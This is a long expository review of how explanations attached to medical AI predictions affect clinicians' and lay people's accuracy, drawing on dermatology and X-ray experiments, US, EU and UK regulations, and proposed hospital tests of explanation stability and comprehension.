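Xu and colleagues ran a larger experiment on photos of skin. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it
- the same with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the same with three similar images that had the predicted label
- the same with reasons written by GPT-4V

They also randomized whether participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's or saw the AI's answer first.

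*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The published abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, has the same group sizes and main pattern as the preprint. The detailed figures here come from the preprint.

In one part of the study, 623 people without medical training each judged 12 photos, six of melanomas and six of harmless moles. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. The participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% on their own to 75.8% with the AI. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

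The table shows how much accuracy changed with each display, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | All photos | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Xu put these at about 13% and 21% when the paper came out, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

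Compared with the prediction alone, text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. One prediction in six was wrong in this experiment, so the overall gain was 2.9 points. As in the earlier heatmap example, the gain shrinks as the AI makes more mistakes. It would disappear if about 42% of the predictions were wrong, assuming that people didn't become more suspicious of a worse AI. A developer who reported only overall accuracy would therefore have found text the best of the four displays, even though it made people most vulnerable to the AI's mistakes.

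There is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that a text explanation affects accuracy more than the prediction alone. Neither the extra gain when predictions were right nor the extra loss when they were wrong was statistically significant by itself, but the gap between them was. With text, the change in accuracy was 34.5 points better for right predictions than for wrong ones, compared with 23.2 points for the prediction alone. The difference of 11.3 points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 21.6.

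Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text raised lay people's accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images did and by 11 or 12 points more than heatmaps. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, accuracy was 12 points lower with text than with heatmaps. In both cases, people accepted the AI's advice more readily with text than with heatmaps, which resembles the findings of Kayser and colleagues.

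Zewe reported in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article about the study, that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The comparison with heatmaps and similar images shows that poor text worked better than other poor explanations, but it doesn't show that vague text was more convincing than specific text.

When the AI was wrong, lay people's confidence also matched their accuracy less well with text than with the other displays. A patient may therefore arrive at an appointment sure of a wrong diagnosis, and Columbia DBMI points out that the doctor then has to find the right one and persuade the patient that the first was wrong.

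### Physicians and the value of the prediction alone

In the other part of the study, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photos of skin conditions and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each. The analysis focused on atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin because doctors diagnose these four conditions less accurately on dark skin. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

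Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. The AI raised these figures by about 21 and 43 percentage points, though the gains varied between displays.

| What physicians saw | Gain, first diagnosis | Gain, any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
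| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Physicians gained least from text on both measures. The data don't firmly support Zewe's statement that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". For first diagnoses, physicians gained 8.1 points less with text than with the prediction alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more. The main text of the preprint gives a p-value of 0.268 for this difference and a supplementary table gives 0.205, which fits the interval better, but neither is close to significant. When any of the three diagnoses counted, physicians gained most with heatmaps.

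The study gives hospitals a reason to doubt that written explanations will make physicians more accurate, but it doesn't show that removing the explanations would help physicians.

Written explanations may have helped physicians judge how confident to be in their diagnoses. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without the AI, and some of this advantage remained when the AI was wrong. This would be useful because a physician who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis is more likely to ask a dermatologist. Xu and colleagues think physicians reasoned more carefully because they were cautious about the explanations, but they didn't test this.

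### Did the physicians really resist?

Wrong AI predictions changed the accuracy of physicians' first diagnoses by at most 2.1 points, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI likewise reports that physicians' accuracy "held steady" even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale.

However, if physicians correctly diagnosed only 11.5% of the AI's difficult cases on their own, their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points, while lay people started from about 70%. Accuracy also misses some cases of following bad advice. If a physician wrongly diagnoses psoriasis, then switches to atopic dermatitis because the AI wrongly suggests it, she has followed bad advice but her accuracy is still zero. Counting how often physicians replaced their own diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would be a more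 direct test.

The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every case that the AI got wrong. If the AI was wrong on two cases, a physician who ignored it and got 11.5% of cases right would miss both about 78% of the time ($0.885^2$) and count as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI and got 70% of photos right would count as deferential only 9% of the time.

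This also complicates the study's finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8% against 72.5% among lay people). Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but less accurate people are more likely to miss the cases the measure of deference uses, so it would produce some such difference even if everyone ignored the AI.

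The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), and it was lower among those who knew more about skin disease. These results support the idea that training protects people from the AI's mistakes. Students are also a better comparison group than lay people, who had a different task. But if the students were also less accurate on their own, the measure would again exaggerate the difference.

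### Seeing the AI's answer first

The comparisons so far come from participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer. The other groups saw the AI's answer with the photo, then reconsidered their own answer after the software hid the AI's.

Among physicians who saw text, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, the largest increase for any display. The study divided 153 physicians into eight groups averaging 19 people, so this difference amounts to about four people. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points across the four displays, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

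The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy, with estimated effects of 0.5 points for lay people (p = 0.650) and 2.0 points for physicians (p = 0.572). The comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because participants gave their final answer with the AI's answer on the screen in one order and from memory in the other.

The preprint nevertheless states that showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong, and calls the results "clear evidence" for having the clinician answer first. The published abstract, as listed by Stanford University, has more cautious wording that fits the data better. It states that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which means that people stay too close to the first answer they see.

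There is still a good practical reason to ask physicians for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's answer. Their diagnosis is then independent of the AI's, so any disagreement is a reason to re-examine the case. However, physicians must spend time recording a diagnosis for every patient, including the many for whom they and the AI agree.

### Why doctors followed the text in one experiment

Kayser's participants were more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with a good written explanation, while Xu's physicians did not seem to be. The two studies' different tasks may explain much of this. Kayser's participants only had to decide whether the finding the AI suggested was present, so each time they wrongly agreed, their accuracy fell. Xu's physicians had to name a disease themselves, and most of their answers were wrong before the AI gave any advice.

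The timing of the AI's suggestion may also have mattered. Kayser's participants saw it together with the X-ray, whereas Xu's physicians appeared resistant when they had already committed to a diagnosis. Kayser's group also included students, who were the more deferential group in Xu's experiment.

A confident tone is a less likely explanation for the difference. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made GPT-4V sound too certain. But Kayser's network had learned from radiologists, who often hedge with phrases such as "may represent", and its text still persuaded people. So a few cautious words in a written explanation may not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

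Neither experiment tested nurses as a group. Many nurses know their patients well but don't normally diagnose skin disease or read X-rays, so it is hard to predict whether they would respond more like the physicians or the lay people. Hospitals might also install systems that differ from the two tested. GPT-4V is several generations old, and a newer model might describe a photo more accurately. Under the same instructions, the newer model would still have no information about the classifier except its label, and a more accurate description could make a wrong label even more convincing.

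Xu and colleagues suggest showing clinicians additional information when they disagree with the AI, such as similar cases or signs that conflict with its diagnosis. If a physician judges a mole harmless and the classifier labels it melanoma, the language model could list the visible evidence for each diagnosis. The physician would then see more than just the evidence supporting the classifier's label, though the list wouldn't explain how the classifier reached it. Neither experiment tested such a display.

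## How explanation errors could reach patients, and what regulators require

These experiments used photos, old X-rays, written cases or a mannequin instead of real patients, so clinicians' wrong decisions harmed nobody. In a hospital, the same decisions could lead to the wrong drug or a missed diagnosis. There is good experimental evidence that an explanation can make clinicians accept a wrong prediction. An explanation could also make them doubt a correct prediction, direct treatment at the wrong target or lose time in an emergency, but the evidence for these effects is much weaker. None of the main rules in the US, the EU or the UK explicitly requires developers to prove that explanations are stable or that clinicians understand them.

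### A wrong prediction made convincing

Suppose an 84-year-old man arrives at hospital short of breath because his heart is failing and fluid has collected in his lungs. The software labels his X-ray "pneumonia", and the heatmap's red patch lies over the fluid. The doctor sees a cloudy area where the patch is, so she prescribes antibiotics instead of the drug that would clear the fluid. Without the heatmap, she might have spent longer looking at his enlarged heart.

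Several experiments provide evidence for this route. In Kayser's experiment, participants accepted more wrong suggestions when the suggestions came with a fairly accurate text explanation. In a preregistered experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

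Students may be easier to sway than experienced physicians, and no experiment followed a decision through to a patient's treatment. The man in the example would also have had blood tests and perhaps an ultrasound of his heart, either of which could have revealed the mistake.

### A correct prediction rejected

A woman is recovering from bowel surgery when a model puts her risk of deterioration at 70%. The screen lists two reasons: the number of blood pressure readings and admission at a weekend. The doctor on call thinks these reasons make no sense and closes the alert. But the nurse had been taking extra readings because the patient looked unwell, and the join in her bowel is leaking. The prediction was right, and the explanation may have accurately described how the model reached it.

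The evidence for this route is indirect because it comes from two experiments that didn't test alerts on a ward. In Kayser's study, poor heatmaps seemed to make participants less willing to follow correct suggestions than poor text did. In the ultrasound study, one participant made larger errors after the explanations discouraged them from relying on the model.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could show one group of clinicians a correct alert with familiar reasons and another group the same alert with odd ones, then count how many in each group go to examine the patient.

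Developers could reduce these rejections by hiding administrative factors and showing only vital signs. But that would conceal the model's reliance on how often staff check a patient, which a hospital needs to know about.

### Treatment aimed at the wrong target

In the ward example, the screen lists low blood pressure as a reason for the patient's 60% risk. Suppose a doctor starts a drug that raises her blood pressure. The next time the model runs, her blood pressure is normal, so the score falls below the hospital's threshold and the alert clears. But the drug has corrected one of the model's inputs without treating the illness. If she is bleeding into her abdomen, she is still bleeding, even though the screen now shows a lower risk.

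This route is an inference, supported by interviews in which clinicians asked for factors they could modify. None of the experiments described so far measured how often a list of factors changes treatment in this way. Most doctors would look for the cause of low blood pressure whatever the screen showed, so serious harm would usually require a second mistake.

This misreading also occurs outside busy clinical practice. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the work of a group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, to consider explainable AI. It recommends counterfactuals partly because they can help people understand "how to alter risk factors to potentially reverse adverse health probabilities". A counterfactual can do that only if someone has separately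 established that the suggested changes would help the patient.

### Time lost in an emergency

A man's right arm suddenly goes weak, and software flags a blocked artery on his brain scan. The highlighted area appears on the right side of the brain, but weakness in the right arm normally comes from the left side. The doctor switches the overlay off and on, then calls a radiologist to ask what it means. The artery is blocked, but the software has mislabelled the two sides on the display, and the man loses brain tissue during the delay.

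Researchers have timed people reading explanations, but not in emergencies. In Kayser's experiment, a written explanation added about seven seconds to each X-ray. That will rarely matter to the patient whose X-ray is being read, but over 100 X-rays it adds up to more than 11 minutes, which could matter to someone at the end of the queue. Longer delays would come from cases like the stroke, where an explanation raises a doubt that takes a phone call to settle. The claim that such delays harm patients rests on reasoning rather than study results, and some of the doubts will be justified.

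### Why incident reports would miss it

There is no well-known case of a patient harmed by an explanation rather than by the prediction it came with. The lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because a convincing report would be very hard to write.

The hospital would first need to know what was on the screen. Many systems may store the score but not the explanation, and recomputing the explanation later may give different factors if the method samples at random or the model has been retrained. Someone would then have to find out how the clinician interpreted the explanation, probably weeks later, when she knows what happened to the patient and may not remember which facts persuaded her.

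Even a complete record of a single case can't show what the clinician would have done without the explanation. Suppose clinicians follow 60 of 100 wrong predictions shown alone and 70 of 100 shown with an explanation. The explanations have caused ten extra errors, and the other 60 would have happened anyway. A randomized experiment can detect this increase, but all 70 cases look the same in the notes, so an investigator who reviews one of them can't tell whether the explanation caused the error.

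Staff filling in an incident form are also more likely to write "missed sepsis" or "software gave wrong result" than to mention the list of factors in the explanation. A search of incident databases, such as the FDA's public medical device reports, would therefore probably overlook harm caused by explanations. Hospitals could make investigation easier by saving each explanation exactly as it appeared, with the time and the model version.

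### Doctors who saw the outcomes

Clinicians might still discover that a system is faulty by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians recruited online. The AI in its two experiments gave each patient a label but no explanation, so the results are about trust in classifications and apply only indirectly to explanations.

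Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

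In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The correct rating was the difference, 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| | Drug works: labelled highly sensitive | Drug works: labelled less sensitive | Drug useless: labelled highly sensitive | Drug useless: labelled less sensitive |
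|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments and rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. When the drug worked, they so often relied on the labels that they withheld it from 44% of the "less sensitive" patients, who would have benefited just as much. When it didn't work, the physicians still rated its effectiveness well above zero for both groups.

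The first experiment also shows how treatment decisions can make a false label look correct. At the average rates of treatment, about 19 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of 30 in the other group. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, but the difference arose because she had treated more of the first group. To see the mistake, she would have to compare only the treated patients in each group, about 70% of whom recovered under either label.

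That can't account for the second experiment, in which recovery didn't depend on treatment. On average, physicians left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, enough to notice that most of those patients recovered. Some of the high ratings may come from misunderstanding the scale. Ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, so physicians may have reported that figure without subtracting recoveries among the untreated. But this wouldn't explain why they rated the drug lower for one label than for the other.

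In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer predicted how strongly the labels influenced treatment, so a hospital couldn't have identified the most susceptible doctors by asking for their views of AI.

The task was very artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so it was reasonable to give the label some weight at first. Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying the results to real decisions. Doctors in hospitals have far more information about each patient, but they usually learn the outcome late, if at all, and never see what would have happened under the other treatment. The experiments are a good reason not to rely on clinicians to discover a faulty system from experience,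 but they don't show whether an explanation would have made the physicians more or less suspicious of the labels.

### The FDA's test of independent review

US law treats some decision-support software as a medical device and exempts the rest. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the two groups as "device" and "non-device" software. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria that Congress set in 2016:

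- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals
- it works with medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines
- it supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- it is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software

The FDA's current guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers support independent review by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. Developers should describe the data in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients. The output should also show relevant information about the individual patient, such as a missing or unexpected value.

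The FDA's idea of explanation is broader than a list of feature scores. A clinician who sees only "lactate +30, blood pressure +18" learns nothing about who was in the training data or how often the model is wrong. But the FDA accepts that the approach may involve machine learning, so a developer doesn't necessarily need a readable model. The agency does consider it helpful to show clearly how the logic applied to the patient, and it warns against overloading clinicians with information.

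Few of the systems discussed so far could qualify for the exemption. A chest X-ray classifier analyses an image, so it is a device however good its heatmap is. In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails the independent-review criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for that review. One example of a device in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), is software that detects sepsis from patient records and raises an alarm. An alert for deterioration within hours would very probably be a device too.

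Whether the FDA regulates prediction software can depend solely on how far ahead it predicts. The agency doesn't intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device. This distinction is a sensible response to the worry that people over-rely on software more when they must act urgently, but the evidence is thin. The FDA supports that claim with one paper, presented at an aeronautics conference in 2004.

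The FDA's guidance doesn't require developers to show that the review works. The legal criterion is what the software is *intended* to enable, and the FDA notes only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. The guidance doesn't mention any test of an explanation's stability, and its recommendations aren't binding.

Software that counts as a medical device must meet the FDA's ordinary requirements for safety and effectiveness. These can include tests of whether users operate the device safely, which might reveal that users badly misread an explanation, but only if the tests include a question about it.

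### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as it must for most diagnostic software. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to explanations.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it.

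Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring proof that users understand explanations. If most nurses read a feature score as the effect of a treatment, it is hard to argue that the developer has enabled them to interpret the output correctly. But the article doesn't set a minimum level of understanding or require a study with nurses. Article 15 requires a system to be robust and perform consistently, but it doesn't extend this to explanations, so a model could comply even if its explanations changed while its predictions stayed the same.

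Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, including the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients but not medical devices in general. A patient whom software ranked low in the emergency department's queue could therefore have this right, while a patient whose X-ray the software misread might not. Article 86 doesn't mention feature scores or heatmaps, so a hospital might satisfy it by explaining that the software suggested low urgency, that a nurse agreed after examining the patient, and why she agreed.

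The high-risk duties don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm CMS, they now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in Annex III. CMS lists delayed standards and guidance among the reasons for the postponement. Those documents could still turn the general wording of Articles 13 and 14 into requirements a developer can test.

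The duties may also change before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the medical device rules the primary framework. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School explains in *AI in Medicine* that AI medical devices would then stay within the Act but no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements. The Commission could restore some of those requirements through later legislation, but Articles 13 and 14 might never apply to a chest X-ray classifier.

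### Two NHS safety standards

In the UK, the MHRA regulates AI as a medical device if developers designed it for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. The National Health Service (NHS) in England also has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that install and use it.

According to Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, the standards require a hazard log, which records what could go wrong, what controls are in place and what evidence supports them. They also require a clinical safety case, which sets out why the remaining risks are acceptable, and monitoring after the software goes live. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, points out that the standards don't define interpretability for AI. He proposes adding explanation outputs to the existing documents as safety evidence.

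Neither standard specifically requires proof that explanations are stable or understood. But a hazard log is open-ended, so it gives a careful hospital more scope to address these problems than the American test does. The hospital's safety officer could enter "nurse mistakes a contributing factor for the cause" as a hazard, with delayed treatment as the possible harm. The hospital would then need a control, such as different wording on the screen, and evidence that the control works. This only happens if somebody thinks of the hazard, and a developer who regards the explanation as a safety feature may not think to list it as a risk.

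### Validation first

The rules leave open whether regulators should require explanations at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods can't reliably support decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows which area of an image influenced the prediction but not which feature in that area mattered, so clinicians tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues preferred rigorous validation on varied groups of patients, and would keep explanation methods for developers checking a model.

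*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that post-hoc explanations rationalise a model's output and give users a false sense of understanding. It recommends that regulators focus on whether a system is safe and effective, through clinical trials where necessary, and not generally require such explanations. Medicine has long taken this approach to drugs. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because they know its effects on patients, although nobody fully understands how it works.

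The best reply is that validation measures how a model performs across a group of patients, so it can't reveal that the child a doctor is treating has a low consciousness score only because he is sedated. A model may also pass a test at one hospital and fail at another, whereas a drug doesn't change when it moves. Even a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut, as happened with the COVID-19 X-rays.

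This reply is a much stronger argument for giving explanations to developers than for using them at the bedside. Ghassemi and colleagues already accept explanations as a tool for auditing models. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could pick out false findings on X-rays, and the model's own confidence was better at identifying them. The example of the sedated child is a fair point, but a plain list of the inputs would help the doctor as much as the scores assigned to those inputs.

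### Models that are readable by design

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can read directly, rather than opaque models with or without explanations. She says a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, it would be the model and the original would be unnecessary. She also argues that for records with meaningful inputs, such as age and blood pressure, a readable model can often be about as accurate as an opaque one.

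The MHRA's expert group took a similar view where accuracy is comparable. The models it examined show why that condition matters. Alattal and colleagues trained three models to predict heart attacks in 10,000 synthetic patients, each described by 22 variables.

| Model | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 46% |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 83% |
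| Neural network | 0.80 | 43% |

The neural network, which the group treated as the opaque model, did worst, so choosing it would have sacrificed both accuracy and readability. But the random forest did better than the logistic regression, and it is much harder to read than a single decision tree because it combines the votes of many. Of every 100 patients flagged as high-risk, 54 would be false alarms with the logistic regression and 17 with the forest. Anyone who chooses the logistic regression for its readability has to justify the 37 additional false alarms. The figures come from synthetic data and one set of design choices, so another dataset could easily reverse the order.

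Rudin's critics can also point to images, where a list of pixel weights would explain nothing because a single pixel has no clinical meaning. Some image models produce explanations as part of their calculation, for example by comparing parts of an image with stored examples, but a radiologist still has to judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant.

Doctors can still misread a readable model, for example by seeing a negative weight for asthma and concluding that asthma protects patients. Readability solves the faithfulness problem, which is a considerable gain, but does little to stop people from treating associations as causes. It also helps only people who are allowed to see the model, which is a problem with proprietary models such as Epic's Deterioration Index.

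### Reasons as something owed

Amann and colleagues argue in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) that leaving explainability out of decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine. A doctor has to take responsibility for a decision, and a patient has to be able to question it. Alattal and colleagues likewise argue that an accurate diagnosis may not be enough without an explanation of how the AI reached it.

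This argument is most persuasive when the patient has information that the model lacks. Suppose a model ranks a woman low on a waiting list for surgery, partly because her record wrongly shows that she had the operation five years ago. Telling her that the model is right 90% of the time gives her nothing to dispute. If the hospital tells her that the operation in her record lowered her ranking, she can correct the record.

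The strongest reply is that an unfaithful reason doesn't meet the obligation. If the method attributes the woman's low rank to her age when the false record caused it, she will argue about the wrong thing and the error will stay. A complete list of the information the model used would have helped her more. An explanation can also make over-reliance worse, and a patient has at least as strong a claim to a correct diagnosis as to an account of it. In the MHRA group's pilot study, trust and diagnostic accuracy rose overall when clinicians saw explanations of individual predictions, but so did concern about over-reliance on the AI's suggestions.

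Hospitals and doctors owe patients some information that doesn't depend on a post-hoc explanation method. A hospital can tell a patient that it used an AI system, what information went into the system, and how well it works for similar patients. The doctor can give their own reasons for the decision, and if they have none apart from the AI's score, the patient should know that too.

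## Testing explanations where they will be used

A hospital that wants evidence that an explanation works has to gather it or demand it from the vendor. The best way is in situ evaluation, which means testing the system with the hospital's own staff, patients, data and routines. Six tests would cover most of the failures described so far. The first needs no clinicians and only the last two involve the care of real patients, so the tests should catch most bad explanations before they can harm patients. At any stage, the hospital can drop the explanation and keep the prediction.

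Some of these tests are published practice, at least for AI systems as a whole. Others are inferences from the evidence on how explanations fail.

| Test | Published practice | Inferred from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stability and faithfulness | Measuring both before any study with clinicians | Using local patients and setting a pass mark in advance |
| 2. Comprehension | Asking clinicians how well they understood | Asking what the output implies and scoring the answers |
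| 3. Reader study | Comparing decisions with and without explanations, with extra errors | Recalculating the result for the hospital's own error rate |
| 4. Silent trial | Running a model on live data out of sight of staff | Saving and checking the explanations too |
| 5. Supervised pilot | Small live studies of AI systems | Showing the explanation with only some of the alerts |
| 6. Monitoring after updates | Monitoring a model's performance | Rerunning saved patients to compare explanations |

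### Stability and faithfulness on local patients

For the first test, the hospital needs a few hundred recent records or scans from the wards where the system will run. These records and scans should include false alarms, which the Australian comparison of explanation methods left out. The test should use the exact software version the hospital will install, with the same explanation settings.

Testers run each patient's record five times and count the patients whose displayed reasons change. They then alter the inputs by about as much as ordinary measurement error. If two readings from the same blood pressure cuff often differ by 4 mmHg, a change of that size shouldn't move breathing rate to the top of a patient's list of reasons. If it does, the testers need to check whether the predicted risk changed too, because the model itself may be sensitive to such small differences.

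Lago and colleagues tried tests like these on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. They used synthetic images because the exact location of each lesion is known. They compared Eigen CAM, which shows the dominant pattern in a network's feature maps, with Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network and records how the prediction changes. Both methods produce heatmaps, and these changed noticeably when the researchers changed the X-ray dose or rotated the image, although the network's accuracy remained stable. One example was rotated by 50 degrees, far more than a patient would normally move, so a hospital would learn more from testing the small differences between its own scans.

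A tester can check faithfulness by replacing the input listed as the top reason with a typical value and recording how much the score changes, then doing the same for an input that the screen left out. If the omitted input often changes the score more, the list is a poor guide to what the score depends on. Lago and colleagues ran a similar test by masking the region that each heatmap highlighted most strongly. The network became less accurate when they masked Ablation CAM's region, but its accuracy held up when they masked Eigen CAM's, so it had relied little on the area that Eigen CAM highlighted.

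In a "white box check", developers apply the explanation method to a model whose workings they already know, such as a decision tree. This can expose faults in the method or its software, but a method that passes may still describe a large neural network incorrectly.

Lago and colleagues set no thresholds, because the right ones depend on the task. The hospital should choose its own before it sees the results. For instance, it might withhold an explanation if the top reason changes between identical runs for more than 5% of patients. A swap between oxygen saturation and oxygen flow is less serious than one between oxygen saturation and length of stay, because the nurse would still check the same thing.

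A hospital can run these tests only if the vendor lets it rerun the model, so it needs to negotiate this access before signing the contract. An explanation that passes may still be useless, because the tests don't involve anyone reading it.

### Scoring what doctors and nurses understand

The second test needs only a screenshot and a short list of questions. Suppose the ward screen reads "Risk 60%. Lactate +30, blood pressure +18". One question, suggested earlier, could be what would happen to the patient's risk if her blood pressure rose. The table gives four others.

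| Question | Correct answer | Mistake it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Is her breathing rate normal? | The screen doesn't show this | Taking a missing factor as a normal one |
| Of 100 patients with this score, how many will stay well? | About 40, if the model is well calibrated | Taking a high risk as a certainty |
| Would lactate also get 30 points if the software compared her with intensive care patients? | Not necessarily | Ignoring the reference group |
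| Did the model use the chest X-ray shown beside the score? | No | Assuming that the model used everything on the screen |

Some questions need a definite answer, or staff could pass by choosing "the screen doesn't show this" every time.

The hospital should look at the results for each question separately, and for doctors and nurses separately. An average score of 80% could mean that everybody got the same one of five questions wrong, and that question could be the one about treatment. Small groups also give uncertain results. If 18 of 20 nurses answer a question correctly, the true share among all the hospital's nurses could plausibly be from 70% to 97%.

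If too many people make a dangerous mistake, the hospital can change the wording and test it on staff who haven't seen the first version. If the second version fails too, the hospital has little reason to continue with that explanation. It could also use the same questions to test whether an explanation card helps.

Training clinicians to interpret explanations can affect how well they do on the test. Before the pilot study that the MHRA's expert group discussed, Alattal and colleagues briefed the clinicians on how to interpret the explanations, and they credit this briefing for the clinicians' satisfaction and understanding. Testing clinicians before and after such a briefing would show how much they learned from it. But an agency nurse on her first night shift won't have had the briefing, so the hospital should also test staff who haven't been briefed.

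This test has a weaker basis than most of the others. Researchers often ask clinicians to rate their own understanding, and the case for scoring clinicians' answers rests mainly on studies in which those self-ratings were misleading. In *Evaluating Human factors Design in Clinician-Facing AI Applications*, Frank, Stevens and Engineer (2026) reviewed how researchers evaluate the AI tools clinicians use and found inconsistent terms and measures. None of the studies they reviewed systematically evaluated the explainability of tools built on language models.

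A good score also doesn't guarantee good decisions. A nurse who answers correctly in a quiet office may still read the list as a set of causes when three patients need her at once.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

The third test, a reader study, measures clinicians' decisions. It requires clinicians from the hospital, past cases with known outcomes, and at least two conditions: the prediction alone, and the same prediction with its explanation. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for AI in medical imaging, advises that doctors perform the clinical task using the AI tool with and without explanations. A third condition without AI helps the hospital decide whether to buy the system.

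The two main results are rates:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions that clinicians follow}}{\text{all wrong predictions they see}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct predictions that clinicians reject}}{\text{all correct predictions they see}}$$

Some clinicians who "follow" a wrong prediction would have made the same mistake without it, so only the difference between the study conditions can be due to the explanation. If clinicians answer both before and after they see the prediction, researchers can also count how often a right answer becomes a wrong one.

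The MHRA group's pilot had no comparison group that saw only the prediction, which greatly limits the conclusions it supports. Eight clinicians assessed ten synthetic patients for their risk of a heart attack. The neural network had classified eight of the patients correctly, missed one high-risk patient and wrongly flagged one low-risk patient. For each patient, the clinicians gave their own diagnosis, then saw the network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations, and could revise their diagnosis.

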